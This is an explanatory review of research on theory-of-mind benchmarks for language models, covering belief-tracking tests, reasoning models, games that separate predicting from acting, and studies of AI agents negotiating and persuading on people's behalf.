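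The study's best-known figures are accuracies of 9 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, each on the type of story that model found hardest. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about beliefs, drawn from stories aimed at the model being tested, GPT-4o scored 61 per cent and Llama 57 per cent. Even these higher scores are a poor guide to how often the models would fail on ordinary stories, because the search looks for stories they get wrong.

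The models often failed even on questions that required no social reasoning. Every character would give the same answer to these questions, so a model only has to know what happened. GPT-4o got 37 per cent of them right, compared with 58 per cent of the questions on which the characters' views differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models are bad at keeping track of a changing situation, which they need to do before they can keep track of anyone's view of it. A bargaining agent needs the same skill to remember which offer is still open and which one a later message replaced.

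The researchers also generated plots at random, without targeting any model. At least 78 per cent of these could be understood without theory of mind, because all the characters had the same beliefs throughout. Much ordinary text is probably similar, so a test designer who doesn't deliberately give characters different knowledge will end up with many items that a shortcut can solve.

### Training for the test

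ExploreToM can also produce training data. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small Llama model on about 80,000 of its questions. The model's accuracy rose from 68 to 95 per cent on ToMi, from 30 to 59 per cent on HI-TOM, and by 6 points on BigToM. On FANToM, the benchmark made of conversations, it fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Sclar and colleagues attribute the last result to the length of the conversations. Their training examples had at most 300 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while a FANToM conversation can have more than 1,000. This explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the training may not carry over to bargaining, which often involves long conversations too.

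Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They used very small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The training set had 3,200 questions, and those from HI-TOM went no deeper than third-order beliefs.

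In one experiment, the models trained only on questions and right answers, with no reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 24 to 88 per cent. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46 per cent. On the original HI-TOM items, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 30 to 81 per cent.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues required models to write out their reasoning and trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. One seven-billion-parameter model learned to write out who had seen what. Giving this reasoning to GPT-4o mini, with the conclusions removed, raised its accuracy on fourth-order questions from 31 to 77 per cent, so the reasoning contained useful information. The smaller models learned to write almost nothing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88 per cent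 shorter while its HI-TOM score nearly doubled. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions reached 89 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent achieved by the model that reasoned at length.

Lu and colleagues infer that these benchmarks may not require explicit reasoning about mental states. This does not imply that the small models used a shortcut, since a model might track beliefs internally without writing anything down. Success on deeper questions than those in training also suggests that the models learned more than a list of answers. But the deeper questions came from the same script, so the models could have answered them by learning a rule about how that script works. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) takes the more sceptical view in its title.

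In the first experiment, training on answers alone raised the models' theory-of-mind scores by more than 50 points, but their scores on a standard set of school mathematics problems dropped almost to zero, perhaps because they had stopped working through problems before answering. A buyer who looked only at the theory-of-mind score would have missed this drop. Reinforcement learning didn't cause a similar drop. None of these models had to negotiate, but an agent that can't do arithmetic will have trouble comparing a lower price with a faster delivery.

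### Reasoning models

Most of the failures described so far came from models that answered immediately or almost immediately. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several of these models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. They wrote new stories because the originals had been public for years and could have been in the training data.

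The models were Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. Each received two questions on each story, and the researchers marked both the reasoning and the answer. Claude earned 20 of 28 points across seven alterations when it reasoned first and 14 when it did not. The other three earned 18 or 19. GPT-3.5 had failed the versions with a trusted friend, a self-written label and a warning by phone, but all four models did well on them.

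In one exchange, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. Asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning makes a model more likely to use an ability it already had, rather than giving it a new kind of social understanding. That greater reliability is still valuable to a principal, since nobody will ask her agent "why?" before it sends an offer.

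The models still did poorly on two alterations. In one, a flower moves between a transparent bag and an aquarium. In the other, it moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks on the first, and all other scores were zero. In the summary of its reasoning on the second, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. That would fit a model relying on the familiar plot, but De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the story is only easy for someone who can picture the room.

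The story's wording may partly explain the models' answers. In Ullman's version of the second alteration, John "looks around the room" before the question. The new version leaves this out and says only that the character comes in and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could conclude that he still expects the flower to be where he left it. We would need people's answers to the new version to tell whether the models misread it or read it as most people would.

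#### Too many false beliefs

De Haan and colleagues also discuss benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025. Some come from a reworded version of ToMi, with separate scores for true and false beliefs.

| Model | False beliefs (% right) | True beliefs (% right) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
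| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned longest, it got nearly every false-belief question right, but it also ascribed false beliefs to characters who knew the truth. Its average score stayed the same, whereas a test with only false-belief stories would have shown a 37-point improvement. The larger o1 had the same tendency, but it did slightly better on true beliefs when it reasoned longer, so longer reasoning doesn't always cause these errors. Ambiguity in ToMi's stories may also explain some of them.

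In a negotiation, this bias would lead an agent to underestimate what the other side knows. Suppose the café owner has told the dealer by phone about the other supplier's $4,500 offer. If her agent still treats the offer as a secret, it may hint at a much lower rival price, and the dealer will know it is bluffing.

### From beliefs to desires

A model's failure on altered stories gives a principal good reason for caution if the model misjudges what people learn from one another's messages, because bargaining consists of such messages. The phone call about the rival offer has the same structure as Mark's phone call about the cat. But this resemblance doesn't prove that the model will negotiate badly. An agent that fails on a short story written to mislead it may do better in a negotiation where it can ask questions and see the replies.

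A pass removes the suspicion that the model only recognises the plot, and it shows that the model's answers depend on who knows what. But the difficult part of all these stories is working out what someone believes, while the oven deal depends on what the dealer wants, so a pass doesn't show that the model can also work out desires.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on whether high scores survive changes to the test items in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They reasoned that a model with a real theory of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions should apply it the same way wherever the logic is the same, so they built two settings that match case by case.

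In the first scenario, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is inside and likes at least one of the fruits. In the second scenario, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box, the two genres to the two fruits, and the wait for the later film to the walk to the basket.

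The researchers first gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each setting and asked what the character would do. Its predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than they matched simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. Taken alone, this result suggests that GPT-4o understands why people act as they do.

They then reversed the problem, giving GPT-4o the action and asking for the beliefs, the desires or both. For example, if Jason walks past a box he thinks is full of oranges, he presumably dislikes oranges. Finally, they compared GPT-4o's answers in one setting with its answers to the matching cases in the other.

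| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Actions | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| Desires | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that the model's answers about desires in one setting account for about 3 per cent of the variation in its answers in the other. Its answers weren't very consistent within a single setting either. When given the mental states it had inferred from an action, the model did not reliably predict that action.

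Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible reader might answer somewhat differently in the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues think this difference in sacrifice explains part of the gap in the predicted actions. They also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the low figure for desires may not hold for later models.

De Haan and colleagues discuss benchmark results that show a similar gap, this time in reasoning models. In MMToM-QA, a model is given a description of a person moving around a home and chooses between two answers about what the person believes or is trying to get. Guessing would get half the questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 96 per cent of the belief questions correctly but only 51 per cent of the goal questions. The figures were 97 and 45 for o3-mini at high effort, and 74 and 25 for DeepSeek's R1.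 On this test, at least, the two models that answered nearly all the belief questions correctly were no better than chance at inferring a person's goals from their actions.

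## Answering a question about a belief and acting on it

Suppose the café owner's agent has correctly worked out that the dealer cares more about price than about delivery. This helps her only if the agent then proposes fast delivery at the dealer's price. When psychologists test people, they assume that someone who can predict another person's behaviour will use that prediction to decide what to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption can't be relied on for language models. They call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because a model can score well on them without using its predictions about others to decide how to act.

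### Literal loss and functional regret

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far a model's predictions are from what the other party does. If the other party makes the moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$ over $T$ rounds and the model predicts $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T$, the literal loss is

$$D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures distance, and $\phi$ converts the moves into whatever the test is about. In their own experiments, $\phi$ leaves the moves as they are and $D$ is the percentage of wrong predictions. But $\phi$ could also convert a series of moves into the beliefs or desires behind them, so the definition also covers the Sally–Anne task.

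They measure functional theory of mind by results, using the regret

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right),$$

where $r_t$ is what the model earns in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best reply to this particular party would have earned. The formula doesn't mention beliefs. A model could have zero regret without being able to say anything about the other party's mind.

In the oven example, suppose the dealer's agent will accept any deal worth more than 50 points to the dealer. The café owner's agent could then get her 77.5 points by securing fast delivery and a quarter of the price issue. If it settles for an even split, she gets 50, so its regret is at least 27.5 points, however well it can describe the dealer's priorities.

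In a real negotiation, nobody knows what the best reply would have earned, because the dealer doesn't reveal his limit. Researchers can instead compare agents by their total earnings. The best reply to a given counterpart earns a fixed amount, so the agent that earns more against that counterpart also has lower regret.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues started with about the simplest opponent possible, a rock, paper, scissors player who picks one move at the start and repeats it for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, always playing paper earns 100 points. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so they earn about nothing and have a regret of about 1 point per round.

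Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly predicted the opponent's next move 96.8 per cent of the time. But its regret was 0.97 points per round, so it ended 100 rounds with about 3 points. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have ended with about 95.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
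| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The simple learning program, which is not a language model, tries each move, records what the moves earn and counts what the opponent does. The third column gives the points that the model would have lost by playing the best reply to its own predictions, and the fourth gives the points it actually lost. Because both columns use the same scale, prediction and action are easier to compare here than on most tests, where a model that answers 90 per cent of belief questions and completes 50 per cent of tasks may only have faced harder tasks than questions.

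The researchers used separate prompts to get the model's predictions and its moves. For a prediction, they gave the model a record of the earlier rounds that ended just before the opponent's next move, and the model had to continue the text. After sixty rounds in which the opponent chose rock, "rock" is the obvious continuation, and a model can produce it without considering the opponent. Continuing the text this way would hurt the model's own play, because the record also contains its own scattered moves and it would make more of them.

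The results for the Llama-2 family fit this explanation. At all three sizes, the version that Meta trained for conversation made slightly worse predictions than the basic version but played slightly better. The differences in play are within the margin of error, but a buyer who ranked these models by their predictions would have had no reason to expect the higher-ranked ones to play better.

### Telling the model what the opponent will do

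A model that predicts well in one prompt may not have the prediction available in another. Riemer and colleagues tested this by having Mixtral, a model from Mistral, predict the opponent's move and then choose its own with that prediction in its context. The predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, but Mixtral still scored 0.64 points per round less than the best reply would have. Following the predictions would have cut this gap to 0.12.

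They then gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move. They also added two games. In the battle of the sexes, both players earn points only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the regret per round.

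| What the prompt contained | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, payoffs and history | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus the opponent's next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus an instruction to maximise points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| As in the row above, without the history | 1.28 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| As in the third row, without the payoffs | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
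| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Even when it knew the opponent's next move, Llama-3 did worse in every game than a simple program that had to learn everything from experience. A player who knows the payoffs and the opponent's next move doesn't need the history, yet without the history Llama-3 did worse at rock, paper, scissors than a player choosing at random (fourth row). Without the payoffs, it did almost as well as the simple program. It seems to have copied whichever moves had won before instead of working out the answer from the rules. The researchers had replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the letters J, F and B, so it couldn't rely on already knowing that paper beats rock.

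Generosity could explain some of the regret in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns 10 points per round and cooperating earns 8, so a model trained to be nice may give up 2 points on purpose. Generosity can't explain the regret in the battle of the sexes, where failing to match the partner leaves both players with nothing.

For the café owner, the oracle condition corresponds to an agent that knows exactly how the dealer will respond and still makes the wrong offer. Such an agent needs to get better at using payoffs to choose an offer, and better theory of mind would not help it.

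### A reasoning model that plays better than it predicts

The last row of the first table shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B is a mid-sized model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Against an opponent who always made the same move, its regret was only 0.07 points per round, slightly better than the simple program. But it correctly predicted that opponent's moves only 64 per cent of the time. It can't have been playing the best reply to the predictions it gave when asked, because that would have lost it 0.54 points per round.

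Riemer and colleagues call this result puzzling and suggest that training a model to reason may damage its ability to predict. A benchmark that scored only predictions would have ranked the table's best player last. The comparison with the older models isn't quite fair, though, because this model played with the real names of the moves.

The model's good play also depended on the opponent. The researchers tested it against tit-for-tat strategies, which react to what the model has just done. In rock, paper, scissors, its regret rose to 0.91 points per round, nearly as bad as random play, and only 39 per cent of its predictions were right. It also did far worse than the simple program in the prisoner's dilemma, but better in the battle of the sexes. A dealer's agent reacts to offers, so these mixed results are the more relevant ones for bargaining.

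### Objections to the distinction

Llama-2's even mixture of moves was the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, so some researchers would call it correct. Riemer and colleagues accept this standard when every player is an AI agent playing optimally. They reject it for agents that meet people or imperfect AI agents, because a strategy designed for the worst possible opponent wins nothing from a predictable one.

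This objection is stronger in delegated negotiation than in most uses of language models, because the counterpart is often an AI agent too. If the dealer's agent concedes on delivery three times in a row, it may be setting a trap. But the agents now negotiating for people are language models like the ones in these experiments, which are far from optimal play. An agent that never adapted to them would miss most of the available trades.

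A second criticism is that many users want only advice. The café owner could ask a model what the dealer seems to want and then bargain herself, in which case literal theory of mind would be enough. Riemer and colleagues agree, but they point out that people base how much freedom they give a model on how reliably it makes decisions, and a literal score doesn't measure that.

Further training may not fix the problem as easily as critics might claim. Even a simple program learns to beat a fixed opponent, but most services don't retrain a model for each user. The café owner's agent meets the dealer's agent for the first time and has to adapt during the conversation.

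Good predictions can lead to bad decisions even in a perfectly consistent agent, because some errors matter more than others. Suppose the café owner's agent correctly predicts nineteen of the dealer's twenty messages but misses the one in which he walks away. Its literal score is 95 per cent, but the owner doesn't get the oven.

The models in these games date from 2023 to early 2025, and the games have two or three moves. Tests on newer models and richer situations have also shown a gap between knowing and using, but what counts as "using" varies between tests.

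### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information. In one, a supermarket customer called Mary takes a can of Pringles to the cashier, and the chips inside are mouldy. The model has to answer three questions:

- *Mental state:* is Mary likely to know about the mould?
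- *Behaviour:* will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- *Judgement:* she paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Language models generated 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators judged sound. The stories don't use words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model being tested has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and several other recent models answered more than 95 per cent of the mental-state questions correctly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored at least 30 per cent lower on the behaviour questions. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored above 80 per cent on behaviour, with 84 per cent. GPT-4o mini scored 93 per cent on mental states, 41 per cent on behaviour and 22 per cent on judgement.

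Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A score of 22 or 41 means the model usually chose the answer that would be right if Mary knew about the mould. The judgement scores are weaker evidence than the behaviour scores, because a reader could take the judgement question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The question of what Mary will do next is not ambiguous in this way.

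By Riemer and colleagues' definitions, however, all three questions test literal theory of mind. Even when the model predicts that Mary will pay, it never has to act on that prediction. SimpleToM therefore shows a gap between two kinds of answer. This matters for using benchmark scores to predict negotiation results because the gap appears before the model has taken any action.

A negotiating agent with this weakness would misjudge its leverage. If the café owner asked, her agent might say that the dealer doesn't know about the other supplier's 4,500-dollar offer. But it might still negotiate as if he knew, holding out for a price cut he has no reason to offer.

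### Forecasting what someone will say next

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations between people from counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and has to choose which of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust is correct. In the other, it gets a written profile of those six mental states instead of the conversation, and has to choose which of four continuations came next.

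Most of the 14 models were good at reading mental states and very bad at forecasting. GPT-5 scored between 93 and 95 per cent on reading, depending on the type of conversation, and between 15 and 17 per cent on forecasting, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 98 per cent or more on reading and between 80 and 87 per cent on forecasting.

Scores below chance suggest that something was drawing the models to wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote both the mental-state profiles and the wrong continuations, which closely resemble the real one. Its invented continuations may fit the profiles better than what a person actually said. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62 and 95 per cent. They attribute the rise to easy clues about the topic, but the change also removed GPT-4o's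 writing from the wrong options.

The items are hard for people too. Human checkers judged only 34 per cent of the counselling items they reviewed clear enough to keep, compared with about two-thirds of the other items. A professional counsellor answered all 20 items in a sample correctly, while a co-author with experience of such conversations got 80 per cent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This shows that an expert can do the task, but the sample is too small to establish how far most models are from human performance.

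In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three models 100 of the forecasting items with varying amounts of context, up to the full conversation, which an agent in a negotiation would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28 per cent with the profile alone, 43 with a summary of the conversation and 65 with the full text. GPT-5 scored only 22.5 per cent with the full text. Both models had read mental states almost equally well, so their reading scores would not have shown the gap of more than 40 points in forecasting.

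This difference matters to a café owner because her agent has to anticipate how someone with the dealer's priorities would respond before it makes an offer. But DialToM, like SimpleToM, tests only whether a model can pick a prediction from a list. Yadav and colleagues call their forecasting task functional, though the model never chooses an action or faces the consequences of a bad one.

### Acting in a shared house

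*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does require models to act. It puts teams of agents in a simulated house with jobs such as opening a fridge or moving a picture frame. Each agent knows different facts, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right state. The researchers then ask each agent what another agent knows, for example whether it thinks the fridge is open, so they get an acting score and an answering score from the same task.

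They also checked that each task was feasible by running it with all the private facts revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the team still failed. In the real test, the agents got twice as many turns and messages as in that trial run.

The main result comes from the harder of two sets of tasks. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Google's Gemini, averaged 45 per cent on the belief questions, and none completed any task in all three runs.

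In one failed run, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, in a kitchen it couldn't enter. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent sent the right number, its partner had no messages left and the run was almost over.

Other agents said too much. In some tasks, an agent has a private goal as well as the shared one. One agent announced in its first message that its private goal conflicted with the team's. A negotiating agent would make the same mistake if it opened by stating its principal's $5,000 limit.

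Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 of them to problems with who knew what and who needed to know it. The label describes what went wrong in the run but doesn't explain why, since an agent that is bad at planning its time will also send a vital message too late.

#### Does the gap come from the models or the tasks?

Comparing 45 per cent with zero overstates the gap, because the 45 per cent is an average over single runs, while the zero is the share of tasks completed in all three runs. On single runs, the seven models completed about 5 per cent of the hard tasks. If runs are independent, a model with a 5 per cent success rate would complete only one task in 8,000 three times in a row. The scores appear to come from about 40 tasks in each set, so a result of zero was almost certain. The models answered the belief questions correctly in all three runs on about 16 per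 cent of the hard tasks.

A gap of 45 to 5 is still large, but it depends on which tasks the researchers used. An AI agent wrote new tasks after studying examples of old ones. The models had already failed 80 per cent of the examples used for the standard set and 90 per cent of those used for the hard set. Failure was judged by how the models acted, not by how they answered belief questions. Selecting tasks this way will produce low acting scores even if the models have no special difficulty using what they know.

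The standard set shows how much this matters. The table includes the four models with complete results, and the last row averages all seven.

| Average per run (%) | Standard: belief questions | Standard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 27.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini-Flash | 27.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
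| o3 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 |
| All seven models | 19 | 19 | 45 | 5 |

On the standard tasks, the seven models scored exactly the same on average for acting and answering, and both Gemini models were clearly better at acting. The selection of tasks can explain the lower acting scores on the hard set, but not why the same models answered more than twice as many belief questions correctly there as on the standard tasks. The questions that came with the hard tasks may have been easier. The size and direction of the gap between acting and answering changed with the tasks, so the gap can't be a fixed property of the models.

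A buyer also wants to know whether the models that answer better act better. Across all seven models on the standard tasks, average scores for answering and acting have a correlation of about 0.6. But three of the models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures, and this lowers both of their scores together. For the four models in the table, the correlation is almost exactly zero. Among them, o3 had the best answers and the worst record of completing tasks. Four models are far too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that belief questions identify the better agent.

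### Persuading people without asking what they think

Even if a model can answer well and act badly, work on persuasion shows a problem with ignoring its answers and looking only at its results. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what they call planning theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone believes and wants and then plan how to change their mind.

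In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the listener is missing four. If the persuader wants proposal A, the game is set up so that the listener starts out preferring C, would choose A after learning two particular missing facts, and would choose B after learning all four.

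The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the listener knows and values. The persuader can see this information in one version of the game, but has to ask for it in the other.

In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win it over, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

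$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. The probability is highest at six facts, where it is about 7.5 per cent.

In later experiments the listeners were people, first with assigned values and then with their own. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

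| Listener | Persuader | Listener's knowledge and values hidden | Shown to the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it chose the right facts far more often than human persuaders did. This is a better result than Llama-3's when its prompt included the opponent's next move, which suggests that a later reasoning model can use knowledge of the other side if someone supplies it. When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued for itself, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts.

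o3 did well with human listeners even when their knowledge and values were hidden from it. It persuaded 51 per cent of the people with assigned values, while asking an average of 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues checked how the program would have responded to the same conversations and found that o3 would have persuaded it only 2 per cent of the time. Human persuaders did no better by that measure, so they too mostly persuaded people in ways that would not have persuaded the program.

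Listeners helped persuaders by volunteering what they cared about, so persuaders didn't need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always stuck with its original choice, but a person could go along with the persuader. When people were assigned values, persuaders seem to have rarely succeeded by fooling them, since people almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen. When people used their own values, persuaders could also try to change what they cared about.

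The results have weaknesses. The researchers discarded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the listener's first choice didn't match the stated values. The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, and o3's lead over people when the information was hidden was not statistically significant with either group of human listeners. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might have failed with the program because it had weak planning or memory or expected a more cooperative partner, rather than because it lacks a causal understanding of minds.

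The study still shows that an agent can get a good result without a good model of its partner. An agent might get good prices from people who readily say what they want, but do badly against a dealer's agent that reveals nothing unless asked. The program in these experiments told the truth when asked, but a dealer's agent has reasons not to.

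## Recovering the preferences of the person behind the other agent

What the dealer wants reaches the café owner's agent in three steps. He gives his own agent instructions, that agent turns them into messages and offers, and the café owner's agent forms an estimate from those. If $w$ stands for the dealer's real priorities, $I$ for his instructions, $T$ for the transcript of the negotiation and $\hat w$ for the estimate, the chain is

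$$w \rightarrow I \rightarrow T \rightarrow \hat w.$$

Information about $w$ that is lost at one arrow can't be recovered at a later one. If the dealer forgets to tell his agent that he needs the oven out of his showroom by March, even a skilled reader of the agent's messages can't learn this from them, though general knowledge about dealers might suggest a guess. Each step can also add something false that looks like information about him, such as a bluff, and a false-belief story has none of these steps.

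### What the dealer tells his agent

People find it hard to put their preferences into words, even when they have money at stake. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71 per cent of the new choices from the written instructions and 74 per cent from the earlier choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given as few as two of the earlier choices, it predicted as well as it did from the full instructions.

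The problem was mostly in how participants wrote their instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, an agent following them predicted participants' choices about as well as one that had seen their past choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. Part of the remaining error probably comes from people's own inconsistency, since even the agent that had seen their past choices failed to predict a quarter of the new ones.

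In Project Deal, the office market described earlier, the interviews that became the agents' instructions took less than ten minutes each. Anthropic reports that one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste very well, but the purchase was useless because the agent had no information that he already owned that snowboard.

Instructions also differ between people who want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write a strategy for an agent that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between would benefit both. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that grew with their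 agents' gains, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in the deals.

The deals still depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Participants' measured characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and numerical representations of their prompts explained 63 per cent. Grigory Bronevetsky (2026), who organised a talk by Imas, noted a figure of 73 per cent for individual principals overall. These figures overlap, so they can't be added. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, outcomes varied at least as much as when people did the same bargaining themselves. The gender gap between principals was the reverse of the one in human bargaining, although the agents did not know anyone's gender.

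This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a principal's preferences from an agent's behavior. In this experiment, every seller had the same alternative and only the prompts differed. If one seller's agent held out for 21,000 dollars and another settled for 19,000, the buyer's agent would naturally but wrongly conclude that the first seller had a better alternative.

In Anthropic's market, by contrast, participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices after accounting for their higher asking prices, though having a stronger model did help. The results may differ because Anthropic compared people by the tone they asked for, whereas Imas and colleagues had participants write and test a whole strategy. Anthropic's market was also small, with a median price of only 12 dollars, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

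### What his agent hides, reveals and makes up

A dealer's agent will try to hide some of its instructions, such as the lowest price it may accept. How well it hides them depends on their form. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had buyers' agents shop for headphones. Some agents received a maximum budget, between 50 and 500 dollars, and an order to keep it secret. Others received a description of a consumer that stated no budget but was written to suggest one of the same amounts. A separate AI then read each conversation and estimated how much the buyer would pay.

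When the agent was given a secret budget, each extra dollar the buyer could spend raised the reader's estimate by 21 cents on average, compared with a full dollar when the agent was given a description of the consumer. Removing every mention of the consumer's job, possessions and circumstances from the transcripts lowered the second figure only to 93 cents, because the way the agent shopped still revealed what kind of consumer it was acting for. An agent acting for a poor graduate student weighed a $40 difference between two models, while one acting for an audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $400.

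The café owner's agent could reveal that she is in a hurry in the same way. If she tells it that her kitchen is idle, it will probably ask about delivery in its first message and keep returning to the subject, even if it never mentions the kitchen.

However, the researchers invented the consumers in this experiment and decided what each was willing to pay. The reader recovered the amount that a description was meant to suggest, which may not be what a real person who fits that description would spend. Three different descriptions of a buyer willing to pay 300 dollars led to average estimates of 290, 386 and 480 dollars. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, so the reader may have been unusually good at interpreting the buyer because both were the same model.

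An agent's own habits can also mislead the other side. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900. A seller's agent would reasonably infer from that deal that the buyer valued the phone at $900 or more.

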